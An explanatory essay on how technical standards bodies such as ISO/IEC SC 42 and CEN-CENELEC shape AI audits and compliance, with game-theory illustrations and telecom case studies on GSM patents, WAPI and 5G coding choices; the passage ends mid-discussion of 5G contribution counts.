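# Technical standards as a source of influence over AI safety audits and risk classes

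## What is a technical standard, who writes it, and what is an audit?

A technical standard is a document that sets out rules or characteristics experts have agreed on for a product, process or organisation, so that many people can use the same ones. Standards specify, for example, the size of shipping containers, how a phone joins a Wi-Fi network and how hard a blow a bicycle helmet must absorb. Most are voluntary unless a law, contract or customer requires them.

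Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on technical standards. A legislature typically requires risky systems to be accurate, robust and properly documented, but leaves much of the detail to standards. That detail includes what an auditor must check, what a developer must record about its training data, and sometimes how to tell a high-risk system from an ordinary one. The people who draft the standards can therefore shape what the law requires in practice.

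Standards bodies are organisations that draft and publish standards, usually by consensus among experts. The two largest are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They officially define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that supplies rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use (quoted by the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*). Some scholars prefer a wider definition that includes de facto standards, which are specifications that most of a market follows although no formal body adopted them.

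Standards have different purposes. A compatibility standard lets products from different makers work together, which is why a bank card from one country works in a cash machine in another. Makers adopt these with little prompting, since a card that fits no machine is useless. A safety standard sets a level of protection or a procedure for reaching it, as the helmet standard does. Part of the benefit goes to people other than the maker, so, as Roberts and Ziosi point out, firms typically need pressure from regulators, customers or concern for their own reputation to adopt one. A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes. The best known is ISO 9001, on quality management. A bakery's ISO 9001 certificate shows outsiders that it records complaints and corrects faults, but not that its bread is good.

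One family of standards can serve more than one of these purposes. Container standards cover both corner fittings, so that any crane can grip any box, and tests of structural strength. Most work on AI standards so far has gone into safety and management. Roberts and Ziosi saw comparatively little demand for compatibility standards, because one company's AI system seldom has to work with another's. The spread of AI agents, which have to connect to other firms' software, will probably raise that demand.

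### The bodies

ISO and IEC are non-governmental organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the British Standards Institution (BSI). According to the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), those members represent about 97% of the world's population, and as of 2010 the two organisations accounted for about 85% of international product standards.

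ISO and IEC created SC 42, their joint committee for AI, in 2017. ANSI runs its secretariat. SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), lists working-group leaders from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. Outside organisations can join as liaisons, which can send experts but cannot vote. ISO lists Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Commission among these liaisons.

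CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and national bodies vote there too. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards for the EU's AI Act. It was set up in 2021 and includes more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). SC 42 and JTC 21 can develop standards jointly under the Vienna Agreement, a cooperation treaty between their parent bodies. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) covers telecommunications and digital technology and admits companies directly as members.

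The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members include 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. Its AI standards mostly cover the use of AI inside networks. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, also publishes standards. Participants in its standards arm pay for membership, and 96% of them come from industry and academia, according to *Technical Standards in Artificial Intelligence*, a training module from the Australian think tank ASPI.

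The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency. Unlike the bodies above, it issues guidance, such as its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, on its own authority and without a vote among members, though it consults widely.

Companies also write specifications through industry consortia, whose voting rules vary. Under the *Guidance on Decision-Making* of The Open Group, a software consortium, each company has one vote and decisions require 75% approval. In AI, reports and tests are published by the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers set up, and by the benchmarking group MLCommons. In Roberts and Ziosi's view, these often function much like formal standards.

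### The life of one standard

ISO/IEC 42005 is a guide to assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. Its development followed the usual course for an international standard.

The impact-assessment standard, ISO/IEC 42005, began as a proposal. Under the current rules in Part 1 of the joint Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), a national body, another committee or certain liaison organisations may propose a standard. The proposer nominates a project leader and provides a first draft, or at least an outline. The committee's participating members (P-members) then vote. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and in a large committee at least five must also promise experts for the work. SC 42 agreed in April 2022 to put the impact-assessment proposal to a vote, and the project started on 9 August 2022, according to *ISO/IEC 42005*, a project page from DIN, the German national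 body.

A working group drafts the standard. National bodies and liaison organisations appoint its experts, but most of these experts act in a personal capacity rather than represent their country. The committee appoints a convenor to lead the group for terms of up to three years, which it can renew without limit.

Once the experts agree on a text, the national bodies have at least eight weeks to comment on it. Many of these bodies run a committee at home that follows the international one and decides the national position. The international committee has to respond to every comment.

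The wider public can comment on a draft standard at the enquiry stage. Every national body receives the draft for a 12-week vote. ISO explains that each body makes the draft available to as many interested people in its country as possible and bases its vote on their comments. In Britain, BSI published *BS EN ISO/IEC 42005* (2024) as a draft on 1 February 2024. If the committee makes technical changes after the enquiry, a second and final vote follows, and no further technical changes are possible at that point. The cover of the final draft from ISO/IEC (2025) gives the voting period as 19 February to 16 April 2025.

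ISO/IEC (2025) published the finished standard on 28 May 2025, and BSI adopted it as a British Standard a month later. The process took 37 months from SC 42's decision to hold a ballot. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven months into that period.

The rules allow a project about three years. If it has not reached the final vote after 36 months, it lapses automatically unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to 12 months. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue of SC 42's work listed standards on logging and on human oversight of AI systems at the final-draft stage. A specification on red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) was a newly registered project. SC 42 had not yet finished an amendment to add generative AI to its 2022 vocabulary standard.

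A committee must review the first edition of a standard within five years of publication, and may then confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it. It can also start a revision earlier. The committee can confirm a standard any number of times, for up to 12 years each time, so a sentence in the first edition may stay in the standard for a long time.

### Consensus, votes and money

The Directives define consensus, which need not be unanimous, as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests". Only the committee's leaders judge whether an objection meets that description. An objector has a right to a hearing and can appeal, but has no veto.

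At the enquiry and final votes, a draft passes if two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes, including those from countries outside the committee, are against. Each country has one vote, whatever the size of its AI industry. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. SC 42 had 48 P-members in 2025, according to ITU. Suppose 40 of them voted yes or no and no other country voted. Eleven negative votes would then stop a draft, whereas the two-thirds rule alone would require 14.

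Companies have no vote at ISO or IEC, but they take part through the experts whom national bodies appoint. Many of those experts work for firms with a stake in the result, though outsiders can seldom check how many. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on who proposes and drafts standards, which is one reason they relied on interviews.

ISO and IEC do not pay the experts. Their employers usually pay for their time and travel, while national bodies or sponsors pay for the meeting rooms. Under the Directives, hosts may not charge participants a fee. ISO and IEC's income comes largely from membership dues and sales of standards. The 42005 guide, for example, costs 181 Swiss francs (ISO/IEC, 2025).

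### From standard to audit

An audit is an independent and documented check of evidence against fixed criteria. For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applications might want to show that it manages AI responsibly. The criteria could come from ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. An auditor from a certification body gathers evidence by reading the company's risk register, interviewing staff and sampling records. If the evidence shows that the company meets the standard's requirements, the certification body issues a certificate, which the company can show to customers.

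An accreditation body, usually a national one, confirms that auditors and certifiers are competent. In July 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies. Accreditors can use it as a checklist. The same committee, SC 42, wrote both this standard and the one that companies are audited against.

Several neighbouring terms are easy to mix up:

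| Term | What happens | In the case of the application-sorting software |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment | Any procedure for showing that a product or organisation meets stated requirements | The general name for all the activities below |
| Testing | Someone measures how a product behaves | A laboratory runs 10,000 applications through the software and compares the scores of men and women |
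| Audit | Someone compares evidence with criteria | An auditor checks whether the company investigated complaints about bias |
| Certification | An outside body attests in writing that the requirements are met | The company receives a certificate |
| Accreditation | An official body confirms that the certifier is competent | The accreditor reviews how the certifier trains its auditors |

An audit can end without a certificate, as when a company audits itself or one of its suppliers. A management-system certificate covers the company's processes, and the auditor need not have run the software.

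In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An auditor can fail a company only on a requirement, so replacing one verb with the other changes what the company can fail on. The 42005 guide contains only recommendations, so a company can follow it but cannot obtain a certificate against it.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

ISO and IEC cannot require anyone to use their standards. Companies face pressure to follow one when somebody with leverage over them asks for it. The 50 experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed described low adoption of international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 among the exceptions.

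Standards gain influence most directly through references in law. A statute can make a standard compulsory or make it the easiest way to comply, as the EU does by presuming that products which meet certain standards also meet the law. ISO (2020) warned on the cover of a draft that reviewers may have to consider such drafts as possible material for national regulations. Compliance with a standard does not settle every legal question, however. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42005* (2025) carries a notice that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

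A ministry can require a standard without a new statute by writing it into a tender, and a supplier that does not meet the standard loses the sale. ASPI notes that standards often enter government contracts this way.

Private contracts work similarly. Where a few large buyers dominate a market, they can change the conduct of all their suppliers by demanding certificates. Roberts and Ziosi expect this pressure to be weaker in AI, because the customers of a general-purpose model are spread over many sectors and no single group dominates.

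Insurance and liability can have the same effect. An insurer may make a certificate a condition of cover, or charge less to a company that holds one. In a negligence case, a court may treat a published standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

Trade law puts pressure on governments to follow international standards. Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade directs member states to base their technical regulations on these standards where they exist. A state may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim. This exception is broad, and national rules differ in practice.

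## How can writing a voluntary standard give power?

A voluntary standard gives its writers influence over other firms once a regulator, a large customer or an insurer asks for it. Some of this influence comes from deciding what the standard covers, how to define it and how to test it. The rest depends on why outsiders follow the standard. They may need to match everyone else, or they may find it the cheapest way to comply with a law.

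### Agenda, definitions and tests

Committees at ISO and IEC settle a standard's scope and main principles first and its details later. The political scientists Büthe and Mattli (2010) point out in *Standards for global markets* that a committee cannot return to a settled stage unless members reject the draft outright. Suppose members have approved a project on how developers should document risks. An expert who joins a year later and wants to limit the risks themselves would have to propose a separate standard, which would need its own vote and perhaps three more years.

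Objections also need a technical rationale, and committees have overruled objections without one. This favours organisations that can pay engineers to write one. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, see a "democratic deficit" here, because many choices about AI involve trade-offs between values, and voters cannot hold a standards committee to account for those choices.

Some of these value choices lie in a standard's definitions, which committees negotiate along with its scope and content. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* notes how political this work becomes when committee members have to turn an idea such as automated discrimination into something an engineer can measure. According to Roberts and Ziosi, a 2021 ISO/IEC report on bias in AI treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. A team working from that definition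 will look for wrong predictions but may pass over a system that accurately reproduces unfair past decisions.

The choice of test can matter as much. Under the "four-fifths rule", a US rule of thumb, discrimination is suspected if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's. In an invented example, software that sorts job applications selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 84%, so it passes. If the test counted only qualified applicants, and the software had selected 48 of 60 qualified men (80%) and 42 of 70 qualified women (60%), the ratio would be 75% and the same software would fail. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a system built to a standard using the four-fifths rule would be illegal to deploy in Britain, so a committee that adopted the rule worldwide would also be spreading one country's idea of fairness to others.

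Those who write a standard can use it to keep competitors out. In 1986 a Japanese product-safety association, at the request of the country's young ski industry, issued a design standard for skis that no foreign maker met. The stated reason was that Japanese snow was different. The committee that wrote the standard had excluded foreign makers from its meetings. The association withdrew the standard after the United States and European governments began a trade dispute, but by then, Büthe and Mattli report, the 1986/87 sales season was effectively over.

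### Moving first

Firms have a reason to follow a compatibility standard even if they dislike it. If two firms, A and B, make products that must connect, each would rather use its own design, but would earn nothing from a product that doesn't connect. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| | B uses A's design | B uses B's design |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's design** | A gets 3, B gets 1 | Both get 0 |
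| **A uses B's design** | Both get 0 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |

Once both firms use the same design, whether A's or B's, each would lose by switching alone, so nobody has to police the agreement. For example, if both use A's design, B would fall from 1 to 0 by switching, and A would fall from 3 to 0.

Reaching an agreement is difficult. If the firms choose at the same moment without talking, then in the only symmetric equilibrium each insists on its own design three times in four. They fail to match 62.5% of the time and earn 0.75 each on average, less than the 1 that a firm gets by agreeing to use the other's design. Both firms therefore have a reason to join a standards committee, and each has a reason to want to write the draft.

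Now suppose A goes first, building a factory for its own design and signing up suppliers. B can follow and get 1, or refuse and get 0, so it follows and A gets 3. This works only if B believes that A will not back down. If A had merely announced its choice, it could still switch to B's design when B held out, and get 1. But if new tooling would cost A 2, switching would leave it with −1, and B can see that A will keep its own design.

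By the same arithmetic, the first mover has to act before its rival has invested. If B has also built a factory and would pay 2 to replace its tooling, following A leaves B with −1, so neither firm switches. Electrical plugs are in roughly this position, because a common design would require hundreds of millions of adapters and, in many countries, eventually the replacement of every socket.

A firm whose design becomes the standard avoids redesigning its products and already has more experience with the technology than its competitors. In mobile telephony, it could also collect patent royalties from other firms that used the standard.

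### When matching brings no gain

Safety standards often lack this incentive. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that two AI developers are each deciding whether to run an expensive safety test. Running the test costs a developer 3. It also raises public trust in the industry, which is worth 2 to each developer, even one that ran no test.

| | B tests | B does not test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | Both get 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
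| **A does not test** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | Both get 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it skips the test, and the same holds for B. They could promise each other to test and both gain, but each would then have a reason to break the promise. Committing to test first does not help A either, because B would then get the extra trust without testing.

Both developers will test if skipping the test brings an outside penalty larger than 1, such as the loss of a contract worth 2. A committee that writes a safety standard therefore depends on an outsider, such as a regulator or a buyer, to make firms follow it. The committee still influences who bears the cost. If it picks a test that A already runs, A pays nothing extra, while B must pay 3 or lose the contract.

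*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) uses the same contrast to separate "network" standards, which are self-enforcing, from "enforced" standards, which need outside pressure. Certification to ISO 14001, an enforced standard on environmental management, can cost more than $100,000 per facility, yet by 2017 there were more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries. Cihon attributes this partly to the way a certificate improves a firm's reputation with environmental regulators.

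### Becoming the cheapest proof of compliance

A law can leave firms free to choose their own method and still make one method much cheaper to defend. The EU's presumption in favour of certain standards works this way. Here are invented costs for a small company with one product:

| Cost | Follow the standard | Justify its own method |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work | €200,000 | €120,000 |
| Evidence that the method satisfies the law | Included above | €150,000 |
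| Risk of rejection (10% chance of a €1 million delay) | €0 | €100,000 |
| **Total** | **€200,000** | **€370,000** |

The company's own approach would cost €80,000 less in engineering than the standard's, and it might be safer. But the extra evidence and the risk of rejection would add €250,000, so the company follows the standard. In general, a firm will follow a standard whenever the extra cost of the standard's safety work is less than the cost of justifying an alternative plus the expected cost of rejection.

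Whether the company has a real choice depends on what the product earns. If it brings in €300,000 before compliance costs, the company makes €100,000 by following the standard and loses €70,000 by using its own method. The standard is still legally voluntary, but the product is worth selling only if the company follows it.

Because of the €170,000 gap, the standard's writers could also add requirements costing almost that much, and the company would still prefer the standard to its own method. However, a product with these earnings would become unprofitable once the additions cost more than €100,000.

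Large firms can more easily use their own method instead of the standard. A company with 20 similar products might use the same evidence for all of them, at a cost of €7,500 per product. If its record with the regulator also cut the chance of rejection to 2%, its own method would cost €147,500 per product, less than the standard. A compliance default therefore tends to constrain small firms most, and they are also among the groups that Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees found underrepresented in AI standards work.

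### Who gets to write

Anyone with a stake can in principle help develop a standard, but some are much better placed to do so. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), which sets out the best-known theory of who gains, Büthe and Mattli argue that influence depends mainly on how well a country's own standards institutions fit the international body, and much less on the country's economic power. To have influence, firms need to hear about a project early, and their country needs to present a single position.

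A European country usually has one national standards body, organised much like ISO. It passes news of international projects to firms and combines their views into one position. The United States has several hundred standards bodies, which compete and make much of their money by selling their own standards. They treat news of international projects as a benefit for their members, and no organisation above them can settle their differences. Büthe and Mattli use "institutional complementarity" to describe how well a national system fits the international one. The fit can be accidental, because countries built their national systems long before international standards mattered so much.

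To test the theory, they surveyed standards managers and experts at manufacturing firms in 2001 and 2002. The firms were in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain, and made chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, or iron and steel. They received 1,385 responses, a response rate of about 32%.

| Survey result | US firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| Expect more standards to be international | 87% | 95% |
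| Think standards should be international first and foremost | 52% | 93% |
| Call (early) involvement important to their influence | 73% | 79% |
| Know of a new standard by the public enquiry stage | Under 70% | 83% |
| Often ask their national standards body for help | 3.1% | 16.0% |

European firms were also about 7 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar US firms to be "often" involved in international work. Firm size made no difference after controlling for other factors. First proposals for new standards departed from US firms' existing practice somewhat more often than from European firms', with an average of 2.42 against 2.06 on a five-point scale. The gap is statistically significant but modest, since 2 means "sometimes".

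These results count against the view that engineers simply find the best technical answer. If they did, American and European firms in the same industries should not differ so much. Büthe's review *Engineers as Visionaries?* discusses two defenders of the older view, the historians Yates and Murphy, who see consensus standard-setting as separate from commerce and politics and rooted in engineers' commitment to the public good. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because engineers may sincerely agree on what works and still have several workable designs to choose from, each cheaper for a different firm.

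Accounting is a useful check on the institutional explanation because in finance American institutions, rather than European ones, pass on information and combine interests well. Büthe and Mattli report in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), a summary of their book, that US interests tend to prevail in international financial rules and European interests in product standards. National power alone would not easily explain both results.

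The survey is more than 20 years old, covers no Asian country and no software firms, and relies on what firms said about themselves. It measures information and involvement better than it measures who won particular disputes. Firms said they seldom asked their governments for help, but a government may act without being asked. *The Politics of International Standardization*, a later dissertation on ISO, puts more weight on political and strategic factors and treats standard-setting as a possible means to technological sovereignty.

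A large company may not have to rely on one country's institutions to influence AI standards. Several of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described big technology companies placing experts on multiple national committees at once. Each country has one vote, so a company can influence more than one vote this way.

### Cihon's early case for AI standards

In April 2019, when SC 42 was about two years old and had few projects under way, Cihon argued that governments and researchers worried about advanced AI did not need to create a new international institution. He said standards bodies could bring experts to agreement, and existing mechanisms such as trade rules and government purchasing could then spread the resulting standards. He urged leading AI laboratories, which were largely absent from standards work, to take part.

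He thought SC 42 was a better place for that effort than the IEEE, even though the IEEE's AI standards were further along. Governments already wrote ISO standards into regulation, and he found no similar mandates for IEEE standards. His judgement has held up fairly well. Many of the European standards for the AI Act derive from ISO/IEC work, though European officials found other international standards inadequate for the Act and commissioned different ones.

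Cihon's warning about incentives has held up even better. He expected standards far from ordinary market transactions, such as safety procedures for basic research, to need a deliberate push. Six years later, Roberts and Ziosi found low adoption, which fits that expectation. Their interviewees also described OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies as largely absent from the committees, since these companies do not need the standards to make their products work.

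Cihon was more hopeful about individual researchers and considered standards bodies an efficient way for them to gain global influence. The interviews suggest that this is harder than his view implies. One participant estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another contrasted well-paid company experts, who spend 80 hours a week on standards, with civil society experts, who struggle to find five hours.

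Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the first companies to accept the detailed rules in the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which Hadfield and Clark describe. The EU's AI Office led the drafting during a months-long consultation, and developers can use the code to show compliance until harmonised standards exist. An easy way to prove compliance can therefore attract developers even if no standards body wrote it.

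### Do firms gain when their country leads?

Two finance researchers, Canayaz and Wang (2024), tried to measure the commercial effect in *Crafting an AI Compass*. They counted the standards published by committees that NIST had identified as important to AI, and credited each standard to the country that ran the committee's secretariat. They then compared these counts with the spending of listed firms from 2017 to 2022.

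A simple comparison could mislead, because strong firms may both invest more and lobby for standards. Canayaz and Wang therefore looked for something that changed the number of standards without changing firms' plans, and chose the rotating seats on the United Nations Security Council. Earlier research had found that US aid to a country rises by 59% when it joins the council. Canayaz and Wang reasoned that countries with temporary seats would also be friendlier to the permanent members in standards committees. In 2021, for example, 5 of the 44 countries on US-led committees held temporary seats. A higher share of countries with these seats predicted more standards from committees led by the United States, Britain and France.

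Canayaz and Wang estimate that a 100% increase in AI standards raises a home firm's capital spending by 0.50% and its research spending by 1.65%. Because they measure spending as a share of a firm's assets, these figures appear to be percentage points of assets. That would be sizeable, as the average firm spent about 5% of its assets on each. For privacy standards, however, an increase of one standard deviation went with a fall of 0.61 standard deviations in research spending. When they ran the same analysis for countries that lead committees but have no permanent council seat, such as Germany and Japan, they found no significant effect.

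The count of "AI standards" is broad, however. It includes 5,456 documents going back to 1972, more than half of them from two committees, one on industrial data and one on coding sound and images. For the committee labelled "Guidance on AI", which appears to be SC 42, the estimated effects on both kinds of spending were negative.

The method has problems too. Council seats may affect firms through aid, trade or diplomacy as well as through standards. The main estimates use data from only three countries over six years. The timing is hard to explain because the model links council seats in one year to standards published the next, but an ISO standard usually takes two or three years to write.

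In a discussion of Canayaz and Wang's *Crafting an AI Compass*, the economist Veldkamp (2024) asked whether firms invested more in the long run or only delayed spending until the standards were ready, and whether the leading countries created new wealth or took it from others. The study cannot settle either question. It also did not observe who drafted each standard or whose technology it favoured, so its results are at best indirect evidence that a standard benefits whoever writes it.

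## What influence did telecommunications standards give the firms and states that shaped them?

Mobile telephony is probably the best-documented case of firms and states gaining from standards they helped to write. A phone works only if it can exchange signals with a network's base stations, so every maker has to follow the same standard. Many of the companies that draft these standards also own patents on parts of them.

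### GSM and its patents

In the early 1980s, western European countries ran several incompatible mobile networks. A Swedish car phone did not work in France or West Germany, and manufacturers could sell each model in only a few countries. Europe's post and telephone administrations began work on a common digital standard, GSM, in 1982. In 1987, operators from 13 countries agreed to build GSM networks, and a European directive required member states to reserve radio frequencies for them. ETSI, founded in 1988, took over the drafting in 1989. The first commercial network opened in Finland in 1991.

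Makers could invest in GSM equipment knowing that operators had committed to buy it. But anyone with a patent on an essential part of GSM could charge every maker in Europe to use it, or refuse to let some of them sell GSM equipment.

Under ETSI's definition, a patent is standard-essential if it is technically impossible to make equipment that complies with the standard without infringing it. If makers can comply without infringing, even at greater expense, the patent is not essential.

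Before the GSM mobile phone standard, patents had seldom caused trouble in telecommunications, partly because national operators bought from the same suppliers for decades. GSM arrived as governments were opening these markets to competition and firms were patenting more. Its designers tried to prevent any single patent owner from blocking the standard. In *Intellectual Property Rights, Strategic Technology Agreements and Market Structure*, Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen (2000) used patent statistics and companies' declarations to ETSI and found that the finished version still contained many essential patents.

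The American company Motorola had an especially strong position. It preferred to trade patent licences with other firms rather than sell them. This suited companies that had patents to offer, such as Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens and Alcatel, which became leading suppliers of GSM equipment. A maker with no essential patents had little to bargain with, so Motorola's choice of partners helped decide who could enter the market.

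The leading suppliers were also experienced manufacturers with old ties to the operators and would probably have sold a lot of equipment anyway. The overlap between patents and market share is therefore weak evidence on its own. Motorola's licensing is stronger evidence because it directly affected what competitors could sell. It also shows that a region can set a standard while a foreign company holds some of the most valuable rights in it.

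### The promise to license fairly

ETSI responded in the early 1990s with a licensing policy, and nearly all standards bodies in the field have since adopted something similar. Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari (2011) describe how the policy works in *An empirical study on the determinants of essential patent claims*. Members make a reasonable effort to tell the standards body about patents that may be essential, a duty similar to the one disputed in the Rambus case in semiconductors. The body then asks each patent owner to offer licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

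If a patent owner refuses to license its patent, the standards body will try to design around it and, if that fails, will withdraw the standard or stop working on it. The body has no such leverage over patent owners outside its membership, who never agreed to its policy.

The policy does not define a reasonable royalty. Suppose a phone sells for €200 and earns its maker €20 before royalties. Five companies own essential patents, and each asks for 1.5% of the price, or €3 per phone. A maker with no patents pays all five, a total of €15 per phone. Another maker has patents that three of the five owners need, so it exchanges licences with those three and pays only the other two, a total of €6.

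| Per phone | Maker without patents | Maker that exchanges licences |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings before royalties | €20 | €20 |
| Royalties | €15 | €6 |
| **Left over** | **€5** | **€14** |

Each owner can say that €3 is reasonable and that it offers everyone the same terms. Yet the first maker earns €9 less per phone than the second. If "reasonable" instead meant that total royalties could not exceed 5% of the price, each owner would get €2, and the makers would keep €10 and €16. Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari note that the policy does not specify whether a fee should be judged reasonable by what one patent contributes or by everything a maker has to pay.

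Some companies can earn a lot from royalties without selling phones. Companies claimed 752 US patents as essential to W-CDMA, the most successful standard in 3G, the generation after GSM. Qualcomm, an American company that sells chips and licenses its inventions, owned the most, with 208. Ericsson had 155, and InterDigital, which made no products and earned almost all its income from licensing, had 94.

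### Good inventions or good attendance?

A patented invention can enter a standard because it is the best solution available, or because its owner's engineers were present when the committee chose. Bekkers and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the W-CDMA patents that companies claimed as essential with a control group of patents from the same years and technical fields.

The study measured an invention's merit by how often later patents cited it, adjusted for age. It measured the owner's involvement in two ways. The first was the number of "work items", or formally approved pieces of drafting work, that the owner had supported. Only 58 of the more than 300 member firms in 2000 had supported any. The second was the owner's voting weight in ETSI, which ranges from 1 to 45 depending on telecommunications revenue.

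Merit and involvement both predicted whether a patent was claimed as essential, but involvement was the stronger predictor. Patents claimed as essential had an average adjusted citation score of 2.24, against 0.91 for the others. In the model with the most controls, an increase of one standard deviation in citations raised the odds that a patent was claimed as essential by about 34%, while the same increase in work items raised them by about 76%. When voting weight replaced work items in the model, the increases were about 32% for citations and 69% for voting weight.

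Bekkers and colleagues suggest that this might happen because committee members know one another well and negotiate many small decisions informally. A member may accept a colleague's patented idea on the understanding that the colleague will accept theirs. In 2010 the chairman of ETSI's committee on patents warned that companies might make a standard more complicated than necessary just to get their technology into it.

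The comparison does not prove that attendance caused the difference. A company with good engineers may produce more essential inventions and also send more people to meetings. The researchers controlled for research spending, company size and the number of patents owned, which helps but cannot rule this out. Citations are also a rough measure of merit, which tends to make merit look less important than it is. Companies declare their own patents essential, so the results concern patents claimed to be essential.

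### WAPI, a mandate that failed

European governments had supported GSM alongside operators and manufacturers from many countries. In the early 2000s, China's government took a more forceful approach to Wi-Fi, announcing that wireless equipment sold in China would have to use a domestic security standard called WAPI.

China had a technical argument for WAPI, because the original Wi-Fi security was easy to break. But WAPI used an encryption method that the government kept secret, so foreign makers could have used it only by working with Chinese companies chosen by the government, some of which were potential competitors. Foreign chip makers objected, the US government took up their complaint, and China suspended the WAPI requirement. China later proposed WAPI as an international standard through ISO and IEC, but the national bodies preferred a rival security standard from the IEEE.

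China controlled access to a large market, which gave it considerable leverage. However, makers and users elsewhere had already invested in ordinary Wi-Fi, and laptops have to connect in airports and offices around the world. Switching would have been expensive and brought little benefit. The Chinese government could get WAPI added to devices at home, and many phones sold there later supported both standards, but it could not make WAPI replace ordinary Wi-Fi.

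China also developed its own versions of 3G and 4G, called TD-SCDMA and TD-LTE, to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. According to the 2023 book chapter *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, China's policy has since shifted towards encouraging companies to help write international standards. The equipment maker Huawei became the most prominent of these companies.

### The choice of codes for 5G

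3GPP, a partnership of seven regional standards bodies including ETSI, has produced the specifications for mobile networks since 3G. Companies join through one of the seven and have their own votes, unlike at ISO and IEC. A large corporate group can have several member companies. According to 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes*, its voting tool has since 2024 limited each group to 16 votes in a ballot, and to eight through any one partner body.

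In 2016, 3GPP had to choose how 5G phones would correct errors in radio signals. A transmitter does this by adding extra bits to a message. For example, it might follow the bits 1, 0, 1 with a fourth bit chosen so that the number of ones is even, which here is 0. If the second bit gets lost on the way, the receiver can work out that it must have been 0. Real codes use the same idea on a much larger scale. 4G used "turbo codes" for data, and two newer families competed to replace them:

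- **LDPC codes** use many overlapping checks like the one above, each covering only a few bits. The receiver goes back and forth between the checks and its estimates of the bits until they agree. Much of this work can happen in parallel, which suits very high data speeds.
- **Polar codes** combine the bits so that some positions become very reliable and others almost useless. The transmitter puts the message in the reliable positions and known values in the rest. The standard way to decode the bits is one after another, which makes it harder to keep delays short.

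On 8 October 2016, two days before a 3GPP meeting in Lisbon, Huawei (2016) promoted polar codes by announcing a field trial at 27 gigabits per second. It said the codes could serve all three main uses of 5G: fast broadband, highly reliable connections with short delays, and networks of many small devices. The trial showed that polar codes could run fast under the test conditions, but not that another code would have been worse.

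3GPP's working group had planned to choose the code for broadband data in Lisbon and to agree on the observations behind its choice. The wording of these observations became part of the contest. The group had already agreed that polar codes were "implementable" but that there were "some concerns" about efficient decoding hardware. AccelerComm, a British start-up working on error correction, joined Ericsson, Orange, LG, NEC, Sony and others in proposing a stronger statement in *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016). They cited the agreed concerns to argue that polar codes carried "significant risk", and also mentioned concerns about flexible LDPC codes.

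The argument continued at a meeting in Reno, Nevada, in November. Signals Research Group's *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), written by analysts who attended, describes the result as "an agreement of sorts" and an "eleventh hour kumbaya". Under the final arrangement, LDPC codes protect broadband data and polar codes protect control messages, such as those that tell a phone when to transmit.

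The split is technically defensible, because data channels need high speeds, whereas control messages are short and polar codes can work well on short messages. It is also what one would expect from a political bargain, since each camp got something. The outcome alone does not show whether technical merit or bargaining mattered more.

Huawei got much less than it had asked for, but the polar codes it had backed became part of every 5G phone, which made patents on their use more valuable. It is hard to say how much more valuable, because companies usually license their 5G patents as a bundle. The decision did not exclude firms that had worked on other codes. By June 2017, Qualcomm (2017) had added polar codes to the LDPC codes in its 5G prototype.

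### What counts of proposals can show

The dispute over codes helped make Huawei's role in 5G a political issue. According to the Carnegie Endowment, US officials worried that Chinese participants were gradually subverting the consensus rules of standards bodies. Much of the public argument has relied on counts of proposals and committee posts.

Huawei leads many counts of contributions to 5G standards. It submitted 43,753 contributions, of which 15,266 (35%) were approved, according to figures from the analyst firm ABI Research published in IEEE ComSoc's *ABI Research* (2023). But the totals depend heavily on what is counted. SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, credited Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm with a combined total of just over 10,000 contributions, of which a little more than 2,000 were approved.

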